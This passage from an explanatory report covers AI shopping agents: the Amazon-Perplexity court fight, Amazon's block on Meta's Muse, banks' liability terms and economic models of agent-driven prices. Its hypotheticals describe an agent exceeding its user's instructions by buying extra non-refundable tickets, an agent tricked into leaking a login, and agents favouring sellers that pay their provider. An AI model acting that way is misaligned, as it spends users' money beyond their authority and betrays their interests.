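Judge Milan Smith added in the opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

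The appeals court cancelled the injunction but did not dismiss the case, although some news reports say it did. The lawsuit went back to the lower court, where Amazon can still try to win with more evidence or different claims. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

### What Amazon can still do

The judges limited their decision to the CFAA and its California counterpart, and to the evidence in front of them. They said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the part of law that compensates people for wrongs such as damage to property. Courts outside the western states may read the CFAA differently.

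Wilson Sonsini lists several claims that are still possible. Amazon could argue that the Assistant interferes with its servers, a claim lawyers call trespass to chattels, or that Perplexity induces customers to break their contracts with Amazon. It might also use the part of US copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks. None of these claims is sure to succeed.

A footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. An earlier dispute shows that a website can win under contract law even when the CFAA doesn't help it. The data company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this was probably not access without authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray, the lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000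 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon may find it harder to use contract law against Perplexity if only Perplexity's users, and not the company itself, have agreed to Amazon's terms.

### The customer as defendant

The ruling helps agent providers by treating the customer as the one who accesses Amazon, but that could expose the customer to legal claims. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could bring CFAA or other claims against Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not liable.

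Prosecution seems very unlikely, given what the court said about Congress. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also held that a police sergeant had not exceeded his authorised access when he ran a licence plate search for money. His department's policy forbade using the database for that purpose, but the search was within his authorised access because he was allowed to use the database. Wu argues that a customer with a valid Amazon password is in a similar position, since Amazon objects to how the customer uses the store, not to the customer being there. But the Supreme Court left open whether limits in contracts or policies can ever count under the CFAA.

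Contract claims are a more realistic risk. Techdirt points out that suing loyal customers would be terrible publicity, but that a threatening letter can work without a lawsuit. More simply, Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of people who use agents in breach of its rules. Wu found no sign in the court record that it had done this to anyone using the Assistant, but the threat alone might deter a customer with years of orders and a paid membership.

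Goldman sees a trade-off. If every website could set legally binding barriers to access, people would have to check the rules of each site they visited or risk breaking them by accident. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and websites do need legal help against hostile attacks, though Goldman expects them to claim more power than they need.

### Agents on their provider's computers

The court's reasoning fits Muse less well than Comet, because when a user asks Muse to look at a kettle on Amazon, a computer that Meta controls requests the page. Amazon could argue that Meta, unlike Perplexity, is itself communicating with Amazon's servers.

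If a court agreed, it would then have to decide whether Meta had authorisation. *Power Ventures*, a case Facebook won in 2016, still applies to that question and requires the platform's permission as well as the user's. Amazon could now cite it against Meta, Facebook's parent company.

Meta could reasonably reply that a Muse user who asks for a kettle is the one accessing Amazon, even though the computer belongs to Meta. It could draw an analogy to a copyright case Goldman mentions about Cablevision, which offered a video recorder as an online service. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. But Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company that supplied ticket-buying software. The facts are murky, but as Goldman reads them, ticket brokers operated the software themselves, and RMG helped by relaying their requests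 through many internet addresses. That precedent would suit Amazon better, though Ticketmaster also relied on other legal theories.

How independently an agent acts is a separate issue from where it runs. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the Assistant relies on the user's direction, and it expressly left open whether a provider could control an agent so closely that the provider itself accessed the site. Suppose a user tells an agent in January to keep the kitchen stocked, and in June it visits Amazon at 3 a.m. to buy coffee filters. The user gave the instruction but may have forgotten it, and the provider's model determined what to buy and when. It is harder to say that this user accessed Amazon than to say so of a Comet user who was watching the screen. This problem could also arise with an agent running on the user's own laptop.

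Wu thinks the location of the computer is a poor test, because providers are moving their agents to the cloud and neither the user nor the platform can always tell where the software runs. Wu would instead have courts presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's right of access. The platform could overcome the presumption by showing that the provider used the visit for its own purposes, for example by copying Amazon's prices into a shopping index while buying a kettle for the user.

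This test follows the purpose of delegation more closely, but it would be hard to apply. The platform sees the agent's requests but not the user's instructions, so it may not know which pages the task required. Muse could also be a borderline case, because training Meta's models on a customer's Amazon visits would serve Meta as well as the customer.

### Why Amazon blocked Muse

Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September 2026, twelve days after its launch. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that the company had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely.

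Amazon gave two main reasons for blocking Meta’s Muse agent (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*). Muse doesn't identify itself when it shops, although Amazon's terms require agents to do so in every request. Muse can also open a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer asks it to. Amazon reportedly sees this as an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts.

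Deutscher reports no direct answer from Meta to these complaints. Meta has said more generally that it is working to strengthen Muse's data protection, which already includes Sentinel and is due to include Muse Confidential VM.

These measures address part of the privacy complaint but not the complaint about identification. Meta could easily identify Muse by adding a short text to its requests, but an agent that identifies itself is also much easier to block. Unless Amazon gives some assurance that it would admit a well-behaved agent, Meta has little reason to comply. Amazon's record suggests that identification wouldn't be enough, because it had asked both Meta and Perplexity to keep their agents out of its store entirely. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

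### The right to exclude and the power to do it

A website may have a legal right to refuse an agent but no reliable way to recognise it, or it may be able to block an agent but have no legal claim against the company that made it. Amazon's loss in court removed a legal threat against Perplexity, at least for now, but didn't oblige Amazon to serve Comet.

The simplest barrier is a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that bots should avoid. It works only if the bot's operator respects it. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) found that by August 2025 Amazon had added AI companies' bots to its file, but Walmart and eBay had not.

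Websites can also look for signs of automation. Amazon's engineers studied Comet's network traffic and browser data to build a digital fingerprint of its agent. Muse should be easier to spot than Comet because its requests come from a data centre. Cloud agents such as Muse therefore seem to be in a weaker legal and technical position than Comet.

When agents are rare, even an accurate detector can do more harm than good by blocking more ordinary customers than agents. Suppose 10,000 customers try to check out and five of them use an agent, which is roughly agents' share of US online spending over the Black Friday weekend. A detector that catches all five but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would block about ten people shopping for themselves. The risk of such errors helps to explain why Amazon wants agents to identify themselves. A detector that looks for the precise fingerprint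 of one known agent might make far fewer mistakes, but only until the agent's provider changed its software.

### What other retailers allow

Few retailers have gone as far as Amazon. The policies below come from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), Rinehart's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (2026) and RetailBoss's *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent*.

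| Company | Policy towards outside agents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them while it builds its own | PYMNTS |
| eBay | Bans "buy-for-me agents" in its user agreement | Rinehart |
| Tapestry, the owner of Coach | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout | PYMNTS |
| Walmart | Lets shoppers pick its products in Gemini, where its own assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket | PYMNTS |
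| Shopify | Requires a person to review purchases, and lets Muse search its merchants' products and use its payment service, Shop Pay | Rinehart, RetailBoss |
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases | PYMNTS |

Walmart, Tapestry and Shopify are trying to make sales through agents without giving up the part of the purchase they care about most. For Walmart, that part is the basket, where it can still suggest other products and learn what the customer wants. A human review step also protects Shopify's merchants from some unwanted orders.

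Amazon can be stricter because it loses little by keeping agents out. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases still ended on Amazon's own website, so many people evidently take advice from a chatbot and then go to Amazon themselves. A small shop that nobody would have found without AI can't count on shoppers coming to it directly.

These policies change quickly. eBay had no AI blocks in its robots.txt file in August 2025, but by February 2026 its user agreement banned agents from buying. A user who sends an agent there may be breaking the agreement without knowing it.

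### Security, server costs and property

Platforms have good reasons to want some control over agents. Prompt injection can harm shops as well as users, because shops may have to deal with unwanted orders and angry customers. An agent's mistakes can also make the shop look bad. Amazon says Comet gives people a "significantly degraded shopping and customer service experience".

Agents can also cost more to serve. A person might open six pages before buying a kettle, while an agent might open sixty and then buy from another shop. Rinehart points out that software can run many copies of itself at once, whereas human shoppers are slow. The extra cost is a better argument for limiting how fast agents can load pages than for banning them, particularly while they are a small part of a shop's traffic.

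The argument from property is broader. Amazon owns its servers, and it says that businesses that buy from other companies on customers' behalf should respect those companies' decisions about whether to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which work with airlines.

These comparisons fit some agents better than others. A delivery app shows a restaurant's menu in its own app and takes the order itself. Comet uses the customer's account in Amazon's own store, so it is more like a friend who goes to the restaurant with a list. A restaurant wouldn't normally expect to approve the friend in advance, although it could turn the friend away.

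Amazon's own conduct also weakens its argument. Its Buy for Me feature orders goods from other brands' websites, and Wu cites reports of brands upset to find their products included without their permission. Wu argues more broadly that giving every platform a veto would be unworkable when the same companies both receive and send agents.

### Choice and competition

The main argument on the users' side is that they already have the right to shop on these sites and should be free to choose how. Someone who finds a crowded website hard to read or a long checkout tiring may benefit from an agent much more than the average shopper. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents* reports that Perplexity, in its November 2025 reply to Amazon, argued that people want good products, low prices and fast delivery, and that agents are the natural next step.

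Agent providers add that a large platform can use access rules to protect itself from rivals. Amazon has advertising income and its own shopping assistants to protect, so it would gain from keeping other companies' agents out even if they were safe. That is a reason not to let Amazon alone decide which agents are safe, though its security concerns may also be real.

The EFF says large companies too often use the CFAA to bully developers of helpful tools. Even a weak case can threaten a small developer, who may be unable to pay for years of litigation against Amazon. Techdirt expects the ruling to protect price-comparison tools, accessibility software and researchers who audit platforms, as well as shopping agents.

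### Fradkin and Imas's conditions

Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas propose a compromise in their essay *Why Can't Your AI Agent Book a Flight?* As Rinehart summarises it, users would have a right to deploy agents that meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to Comet and Muse as an illustration that is not part of their proposal.

| Condition | Comet | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| It works through the user's own browser and login details | Yes | It uses the user's login but a browser on Meta's computers |
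| It acts only at the user's direction | Yes, on the evidence in the Amazon case | Mostly, though Meta designed it to act on its own initiative more than a chatbot does |
| It identifies itself as an AI agent working for a specific user | Not in the conduct that led to the lawsuit | No, according to Amazon |
| It collects no more data than the transaction needs | The lower court found that it sent data to Perplexity to carry out users' tasks | Uncertain, because Meta can train on interactions unless users opt out |

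Neither agent clearly meets all four conditions. Perplexity could meet the condition it fails by adding a user-agent string, but Muse might need a different design. Requiring agents to use the user's own browser seems too strict, because it would exclude most cloud agents, including those that work when the user's laptop is off. Requiring agents to identify themselves and setting limits on data would protect platforms more directly.

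The proposal would also remove the awkward choice Meta and Perplexity now face over whether their agents should identify themselves. Doing so today mainly makes an agent easier to block, but under the proposal it would give the agent a right to enter.

Rinehart thinks such a right would be premature, because the government would have to override private contracts and companies might have to rebuild their systems for outside software before anyone had agreed on technical standards. Fradkin and Imas would allow reasonable security requirements, but Rinehart replies that researchers are only beginning to understand the risks. This concern has some merit, since a badly drafted right could force a shop to admit an agent that attackers had learned to control. But waiting leaves each platform to set the terms for agents that compete with its own.

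## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake?

The user currently bears the loss in most cases. Contract law often holds people to what their agents buy, payment law mainly protects them against strangers, and several large US banks now tell customers that they use agents at their own risk. But most of these rules long predate AI agents, and even payment companies are unsure how they apply. Mike Lozanoff, head of merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, said it wasn't clear who would have to correct the mistake if an agent bought something it hadn't been told to buy, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*.

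Suppose a user asks an agent for one refundable train ticket, and the agent buys two non-refundable tickets at $100 each. The extra ticket wastes $100, and if the user cancels the trip, the whole $200 is lost. The loss could fall on the user, the railway, the user's bank or the agent provider.

### Does the agent's click bind the user?

If the user approved the basket, they almost certainly bear the loss. Muse's payments through Link and purchases with ChatGPT Wallet both require this approval. A user who approved two non-refundable tickets without reading the screen is in much the same position as any shopper who hurries through a checkout.

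The case is harder if the user never saw the basket, for example because the agent was signed in to the user's railway account and paid with a saved card. Most US states, though not New York, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. As the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains, two parties' software can form a contract under this law "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. So the user can't get out of the purchase just because no human looked at it. But this provision doesn't settle what happens when the software doesn't follow its instructions.

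Courts could apply the law on human representatives. Under that law, a human assistant sent to buy one ticket generally can't commit the employer to a second, unless the employer has given the seller good reason to believe that the assistant may buy both, which is called apparent authority. Courts could instead treat the AI agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The extra ticket would then be similar to the user's own typing error, and the user would probably have to pay for it.

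In the example, both approaches may well lead to the same result, because the railway received an order from the customer's account, paid for with the customer's card, and had no reason to doubt it.

The default rule in European law protects the user more. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who's Consenting?*, argues that an agent's click binds the user only within the authority the user gave it. Under most European civil codes, a purchase beyond that authority is generally unenforceable against the user. But the same exception for apparent authority applies, so the railway could make the same argument in Paris as in Chicago. Rida, a trainee technology lawyer, is applying general principles rather than reporting a court's decision.

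### Does the railway have to cancel?

If the contract is valid, the railway can normally rely on its no-refund terms. The user could argue that the purchase was a mistake, but courts are more willing to release a buyer from a mistake that the seller must have noticed, and an order for two train tickets would look ordinary to a person or an AI agent. By contrast, the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) gives the example of an AI that orders 260 chicken nuggets from a restaurant. Someone in the kitchen would easily spot that error, though another AI agent taking the order might not.

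In the EU, who bears the loss can also depend on what the agent bought. Someone whose agent bought two kettles online instead of one could usually return the extra one within 14 days without giving a reason, but that right doesn't cover passenger transport.

The user might also object that only the agent saw the words "non-refundable". Many laws require businesses to give consumers certain information, but the Consumer Bankers Association points out that these laws don't address whether telling the consumer's agent is enough. Some participants at its 2025 symposium thought agents might read dense terms better than people, though that helps only if the agent acts on what it reads or passes it on.

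### Unauthorised payments and regretted ones

A customer who can't get a refund from the railway may turn to the bank. Banks have to refund most of an unauthorised payment, such as one a thief makes with a stolen card, but they usually owe nothing for a payment the customer authorised and later regretted.

In the US, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and bank transfers. A customer who reports an unauthorised payment within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, and one who reports it later but within 60 days loses at most $500. After that, the cap no longer applies. The bank must also prove that a disputed payment was authorised. If the two tickets counted as unauthorised and the user reported them the next morning, the bank would bear at least $150 of the $200.

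An AI agent's payments may not count as unauthorised, because of an exception in the text published on eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations. The exception applies if the customer gave the person who made the payment an "access device", unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account, which would include a password. Under the official interpretation, the customer is fully liable even if that person spends more than the customer allowed. The interpretation gives relatives and co-workers as examples (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*) and doesn't mention AI agents.

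The user probably pays even if software is not a person, because a payment is unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" made it. If the agent is just a tool, the consumer made the payment, so it isn't unauthorised. If the relevant person is the company behind the agent, the consumer gave that company access, so the exception applies.

Dickinson Bradshaw is less sure and warns that banks may end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' errors. The table shows how the details could change the outcome for a payment from a US bank account.

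| What happened | Was the payment unauthorised? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved two tickets without reading the screen | No | The user |
| The agent had the user's bank login and exceeded its instructions | Probably not, but courts don't appear to have tested this | The user |
| The user had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments | Yes | The bank |
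| A thief tricked the agent into revealing the login and bought the tickets | Probably, because the thief obtained the login by fraud | Mostly the bank, though some banks' terms put it on the user |

A similar rule caps a credit cardholder's liability at $50. It doesn't protect the cardholder if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card, and an agent that the user allowed to shop with it may well have that authority. The card networks go further than the law by waiving the $50 and giving customers extra rights to dispute a charge. New payment methods, such as those based on cryptocurrency, may offer none of these protections. An agent that picked one to save its user a small fee could give up the user's refund rights without the user realising.

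The EU's payment rules also distinguish unauthorised payments from those the customer authorised but later regrets, and usually cap the customer's loss at €50 when someone misuses a lost or stolen card. They often require strong customer authentication, which means two independent checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint. This makes it harder for an agent to pay without its user, and for a user who passed both checks to deny having authorised the payment.

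### The banks' own terms

In the autumn of 2026, several large US banks tried to settle by contract who bears the loss. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by 송, PNC and Citizens had followed JPMorgan and Bank of America in making customers responsible for what their agents do, and Citi went further.

Citi (2026) added a section on AI agents to its online banking agreement in November. Citi warns customers not to let outside agents into their accounts. If they do, Citi treats "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". The customer is responsible when the agent misreads an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. If the agent leaks the customer's login, Citi also treats a stranger's use of that login as authorised.

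Other banks' terms are milder. According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests sent through an AI tool as if they came from the customer. Truist has not approved any AI agent, but from 14 January 2027 it may treat an agent's instructions as authorised until the customer changes the login or tells the bank to stop, according to its *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*. Regulation E already has a similar rule for a relative who has the password.

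Citi's section covers agents that use Citi's own website or app. If the agent bought the train tickets on the railway's website with a Citi card, the ordinary card rules would apply instead. Citi also makes an exception for what "applicable law" permits, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let customers sign away the rights it gives them. A bank therefore can't turn a theft into an authorised payment just by calling it one. The clause on leaked logins looks the most vulnerable to a challenge, while the clause on agents that exceed their authority may mostly restate the law.

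PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents.

The banks have a reasonable case against bearing the loss. They didn't choose the agent, and as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Banks have to prove authorisation, and this makes it much harder. If they had to refund every unwanted ticket, they would in effect be insuring Meta and OpenAI against their own mistakes.

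Banks also have a commercial reason to discourage agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. In October, Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in, and JPMorgan said it would block them. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account. This would prevent many errors, but it would also slow down an agent trying to move savings to an account with a better rate.

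### The CMA's guidance covers the other side

In the UK, a business is responsible if an AI agent it uses does something illegal, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The CMA can fine a company that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If the railway's own agent told customers that a ticket was refundable when it wasn't, the railway would be responsible.

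In the example, though, the agent that made the mistake belongs to the buyer. The buyer is a consumer, so the duties of a business don't apply to them. The railway is a business, but it didn't choose or train the agent. The agent's provider is also a business and has to deal fairly with its customers, but it doesn't necessarily break the law when its agent buys the wrong ticket by mistake. The guidance helps people who deal with a company's agent much more than people who use their own.

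### Proof of what the user allowed

Many of these disputes would be easier to resolve if the railway could check the agent's authority before selling the tickets. The EU is building a way to do this into its digital identity wallet, an app that lets people prove facts about themselves. Rida explains that the wallet can hold an attestation, which is digital proof, for example, that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. The attestation can also limit what the agent may do and for how long, and the merchant can verify it online.

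In a European version of the example, with tickets at €100 each, the railway would see at once that the €200 order exceeded a €100 limit. If it sold both tickets anyway, it would struggle to claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. But if the user had set the limit at €200 to leave some room, the order would pass, and the certificate would become evidence against the user. The railway's software would detect the missing refund option only if the certificate recorded that condition in a form the software could check.

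An attestation restrains the agent, as a technical spending cap does, but it also lets the seller see the limit. Attestations will take time to become useful because the wallet is being rolled out gradually and only some private companies will have to accept it, mainly in sectors such as banking and telecoms that need strong identification.

### Can the user claim from the agent provider?

The provider seems the obvious party to pay, because it built the agent that made the mistake. Rida expects users in Europe to claim against the provider when an agent exceeds clear instructions, either under their contract or under product liability law, which now expressly covers software. A contract claim is more promising for the train tickets, because EU product liability law covers injury and damaged property or data, not bad purchases.

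US users could sue too, but the Consumer Bankers Association's participants doubted that many would do so over small sums. Pursuing a $100 claim can easily cost more than $100. Most online services' terms also contain arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker and stop customers from bringing class actions. Users have little power to negotiate better terms and rarely read the ones they accept. The tort claims that the Ninth Circuit left open in Amazon's case wouldn't help users either, because those claims would belong to Amazon.

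A user has a stronger claim if the provider broke a specific promise. For example, if the provider advertised that its agent always asks before paying, and the agent bought tickets without asking, the user could argue that the advertising was deceptive. The claim would be much weaker if the provider had promised only to try its best.

Companies can also choose to cover these losses. American Express is introducing Agent Purchase Protection, which extends its safeguards to purchases by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*.

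An agent provider could probably afford something similar. If one purchase in 1,000 went wrong and each error cost $100, a full guarantee would cost 10 cents per purchase. Even if one in 100 went wrong, it would cost $1, less than the $4 that a 2% transaction fee would earn on a $200 order. These rates are invented. Some users would also blame the agent for purchases they regretted, but the provider could check many of these claims against its log of what the user asked for. A guarantee would also make the company best placed to reduce errors pay for them.

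## Do agents lower prices and improve choice for buyers?

Agents should lower prices when they compare offers that their users would otherwise ignore, because a seller that charges too much then loses more customers. Economists have proved this for simple markets, but they have also found conditions in which agents raise prices or leave some buyers worse off. Nearly all of this work consists of theorems and simulations rather than observations of agents buying from real shops.

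### Why comparing lowers prices

Varian's *A Model of Sales* (1980) explains why shops keep changing their prices instead of settling on one. In the model, some buyers know every price and go to the cheapest shop, while others choose a shop at random. Armstrong's *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (2015) presents a version with a fixed number of shops, which makes the effect of comparing prices easy to calculate.

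Suppose several shops sell the same kettle and pay nothing to supply it. Each buyer wants one kettle and will pay at most $100. A share s of buyers compares all the prices, and the rest choose a shop at random. Each shop charges everyone the same price and sets it without knowing what the others will charge.

No single price can last in this market. If every shop charged $100, one of them could win all the buyers who compare prices by charging $99. Shops would keep undercutting each other until the price was so low that one could earn more by charging $100 to the buyers who don't compare. Shops therefore vary their prices unpredictably, which looks to customers like occasional sales.

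A shop that charges $100 sells only to its share of the buyers who don't compare. If there are n shops, that is (1 − s)/n of all buyers, so the shop earns $100 × (1 − s)/n for each buyer in the market. Every other price it uses must earn the same on average, or it would stop using the less profitable ones. All n shops together therefore earn $100 × (1 − s) per buyer. Because the kettles cost nothing to supply, this is also what buyers pay:

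average price paid = $100 × (1 − s)

Buyers pay $80 on average if 20% of them compare prices, and $40 if 60% do. The table shows what each group pays, calculated from Armstrong's equations.

| Share who compare | Number of shops | Buyers who compare pay | Other buyers pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | $76 | $81 | $80 |
| 20% | 4 | $66 | $84 | $80 |
| 60% | 2 | $36 | $46 | $40 |
| 60% | 4 | $28 | $59 | $40 |

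People who never compare prices pay less when others do. With two shops, their average price falls from $81 to $46. Adding more shops doesn't change the average price across all buyers, but it widens the gap between what the two groups pay. Each shop is then less likely to be the cheapest, so it relies more on customers who don't compare.

Assuming zero supply costs usually overstates the fall in prices. If the kettle cost $60 to supply, the average price would fall from $92 to $76. The assumption that the number of shops is fixed matters less, because the average price is the same in Varian's original model, where shops pay fixed costs such as rent and new ones open until profits disappear. The money that would have been profit covers the fixed costs of the extra shops instead.

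The share of buyers who compare prices also depends on how much effort it takes, and agents could make the biggest difference by reducing that effort. In Armstrong's example with two shops, nobody compares if doing so takes $20 worth of effort, and both shops charge $100. If an agent cut the effort to $5 worth, about 95% of buyers could end up comparing, and price and effort together would come to roughly $10 per buyer. The share wouldn't reach 100%, because if everyone else compared, both shops would charge close to their costs and comparing wouldn't be worth the effort.

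### Agents that are biased or check few shops

An agent that accepts the first suitable offer, as many did in Microsoft's simulated market, puts no pressure on prices. Suppose 60% of buyers use agents, but a third of those agents ignore price and choose a shop roughly at random. Only 40% of buyers then compare prices, so the average price is $60 instead of $40. If the biased agents all favour the same shop, that shop has even more reason to charge $100.

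Commissions can lead buyers to pay more. Armstrong describes a model, developed with Jidong Zhou, in which a salesperson steers buyers who don't compare products towards whichever supplier pays the highest commission. Suppliers with higher prices pay higher commissions, so these buyers end up with the most expensive product. An AI agent could have the same effect if it favoured suppliers that paid its provider.

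Checking only a few shops does less damage. Suppose there are four shops, 60% of buyers use agents, and each agent checks two shops at random. A shop that charges $100 still loses every buyer who uses an agent, so the average price paid remains $40. Buyers with agents pay $36 instead of $28 because they miss some of the lowest prices, while other buyers pay $46 instead of $59. This result holds only if different agents check different shops. If every agent checked the same two, the other two shops would have no reason to charge less than $100.

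### Prices set for each buyer

Buyers without agents benefit in Varian's model because a shop must charge everyone the same price. If shops could tell who was comparing prices, they would compete only for those customers. In the example, people with agents would pay almost nothing and everyone else would pay $100. The average would still be $40 if 60% of buyers used agents, but the rest would no longer benefit from other people's agents. Agents that identify themselves to shops, as Amazon wants, would make it easier for shops to charge the two groups different prices.

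The average stays the same here because everyone buys one kettle at any price up to $100. More generally, Armstrong and Vickers (2019), in *Discriminating against Captive Customers*, find that charging captive customers a different price harms consumers overall when sellers are roughly alike, but tends to help them when sellers differ enough.

Sellers could also estimate how much each person is willing to pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model shopped for a consumer whose tastes and identity it knew from a written description. The seller's side could infer the consumer's willingness to pay from the conversation alone. If a consumer was willing to pay $50 more, the seller's estimate rose by about $50. The agent's questions and preferences revealed this information without the agent having to disclose a budget.

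Alavi and Nozari argue that telling the agent to keep secrets can't fix this, because it has to describe what its user wants in order to find it. They propose changing how agents are built, which would make them somewhat less personalised. A simpler protection is to get several quotes. A hotel that knows a traveller would pay $300 still can't charge that much if the traveller's agent has an equally good offer at $150. The risk is greatest when an agent negotiates with only one seller or wants something that few sellers offer.

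### When better choices raise prices

An agent that serves its user perfectly can still lead sellers to charge more. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, prove this in a model with three products of high, middle and low quality. A platform sells two of them, and the third is available only elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers compare the two on the platform and focus too much on the difference in price. This keeps prices down, because sellers can't charge for all of a better product's extra quality.

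An agent can find the third product outside the platform, which increases competition. It also gives quality its proper weight, which lets sellers charge more for the better products. The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case with three products of quality 3, 2 and 1. Shoppers value each unit of quality at anywhere from $0 to $100, but without an agent they give quality only 70% of its proper weight. The last column shows the average shopper's gain, which is the product's value minus its price.

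| | High quality | Middle quality | Low quality | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, platform sells high and low | $76 | Not on the platform | $13 | $83 |
| No AI, platform sells high and middle | $42 | $14 | Not on the platform | $112 |
| Agent that compares all three | $58 | $15 | $4 | $102 |

Whether the agent helps or hurts shoppers depends on which products the platform had sold. If it had sold the high- and low-quality products, the agent brings in a strong new competitor and both prices fall. If it had sold the high- and middle-quality products, the new competitor is too weak to offset the upward pressure on prices from the agent's more accurate view of quality, so both prices rise.

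Guo and colleagues also consider an assistant that recommends the two best products and leaves the choice to the user. Even when the ranking is correct and prices fall, a user who would have bought the best product may see it beside the second-best, focus mainly on the price difference, and switch to the product that suits them less. An agent that chooses for the user avoids this mistake. But the agent in the model knows exactly what its user values and never favours a seller, and no one has shown this for the agents on sale.

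In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) distinguish two benefits of agents. Agents can make each check of a firm take less effort, and they can find out more before a purchase. In the model, buyers arrive one after another, check firms through a series of pass-or-fail tests, and learn from earlier buyers' experience. If prices are fixed, making checks easier leaves buyers better off in the long run. The same holds when firms can change their prices, though the proof then assumes that all the firms buyers still use are equally good.

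More informative checks by agents can leave buyers worse off. Suppose six caterers offer the right cuisine for a party, and an agent discovers that only one can also prepare a nut-free menu. The host avoids a bad match, but that caterer no longer has to compete with the other five. Lucier and colleagues prove that this loss of competition can outweigh the benefit buyers get from better matches.

If a platform records only that a caterer failed a check, later customers can't tell whether the problem was with nuts or with a busy weekend, and a good firm may lose business unfairly. When prices are fixed, recording the result of each check prevents this, but it doesn't restore the lost price competition.

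### Buyers without an agent

In Varian's model, people without agents gain from those who have them, but hidden fees can reverse this. Suppose it costs $80 to rent out a car, and competing firms charge $70 plus a $10 fee that customers could avoid but don't. If agents help half the customers avoid the fee, firms lose $5 per rental on average and must raise the basic price to $75. People with agents then pay $75, while everyone else pays $85.

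Huang and Xiao simulated a car rental market in which six AI sellers could change their prices, fees and cancellation procedures. Half of the renters received an agent, which saved them $13.70 a day when the sellers kept their original terms, but only $8.70 once the sellers had responded, mostly by raising the basic rate. About $5 of the remaining saving came from lower bills. The rest came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and taken expensive taxis.

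A simpler simulation with sellers that followed fixed rules had predicted that people without agents would pay $3.60 more a day. In the main simulation they paid only $0.38 more, though the true effect could have been anywhere from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. One reason the increase was smaller is that sellers dropped or reduced some of the fees, which helped everyone. But when Huang and Xiao used a different AI model for all the roles, people without agents saved $4.70 a day.

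The result therefore depends heavily on how sellers behave, and AI sellers may not behave like car rental companies. Real people rarely read the small print, so they may gain more than the simulated renters did from an agent that reads the contract. They may gain less than the simulated renters did from an agent that makes sure they book a car.

### Does searching more platforms help?

An agent can search several platforms before its user chooses one. Hong and colleagues measured the benefit by taking products that real Amazon customers had rated highly and checking whether simulated shoppers found them. The product was among the candidates about a fifth of the time when a shopper entered one of six platforms, and almost nine-tenths of the time when an agent queried all six. Shoppers also bought the product more than four times as often when they used the agent.

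Much of this gain follows from the set-up. Shoppers without an agent entered a platform at random, whereas a real person looking for a guitar has some idea which shop to try. Each platform that stocked the product also had at least an 80% chance of offering it. These two assumptions alone would have made the product available 20% of the time without an agent and 87% with one.

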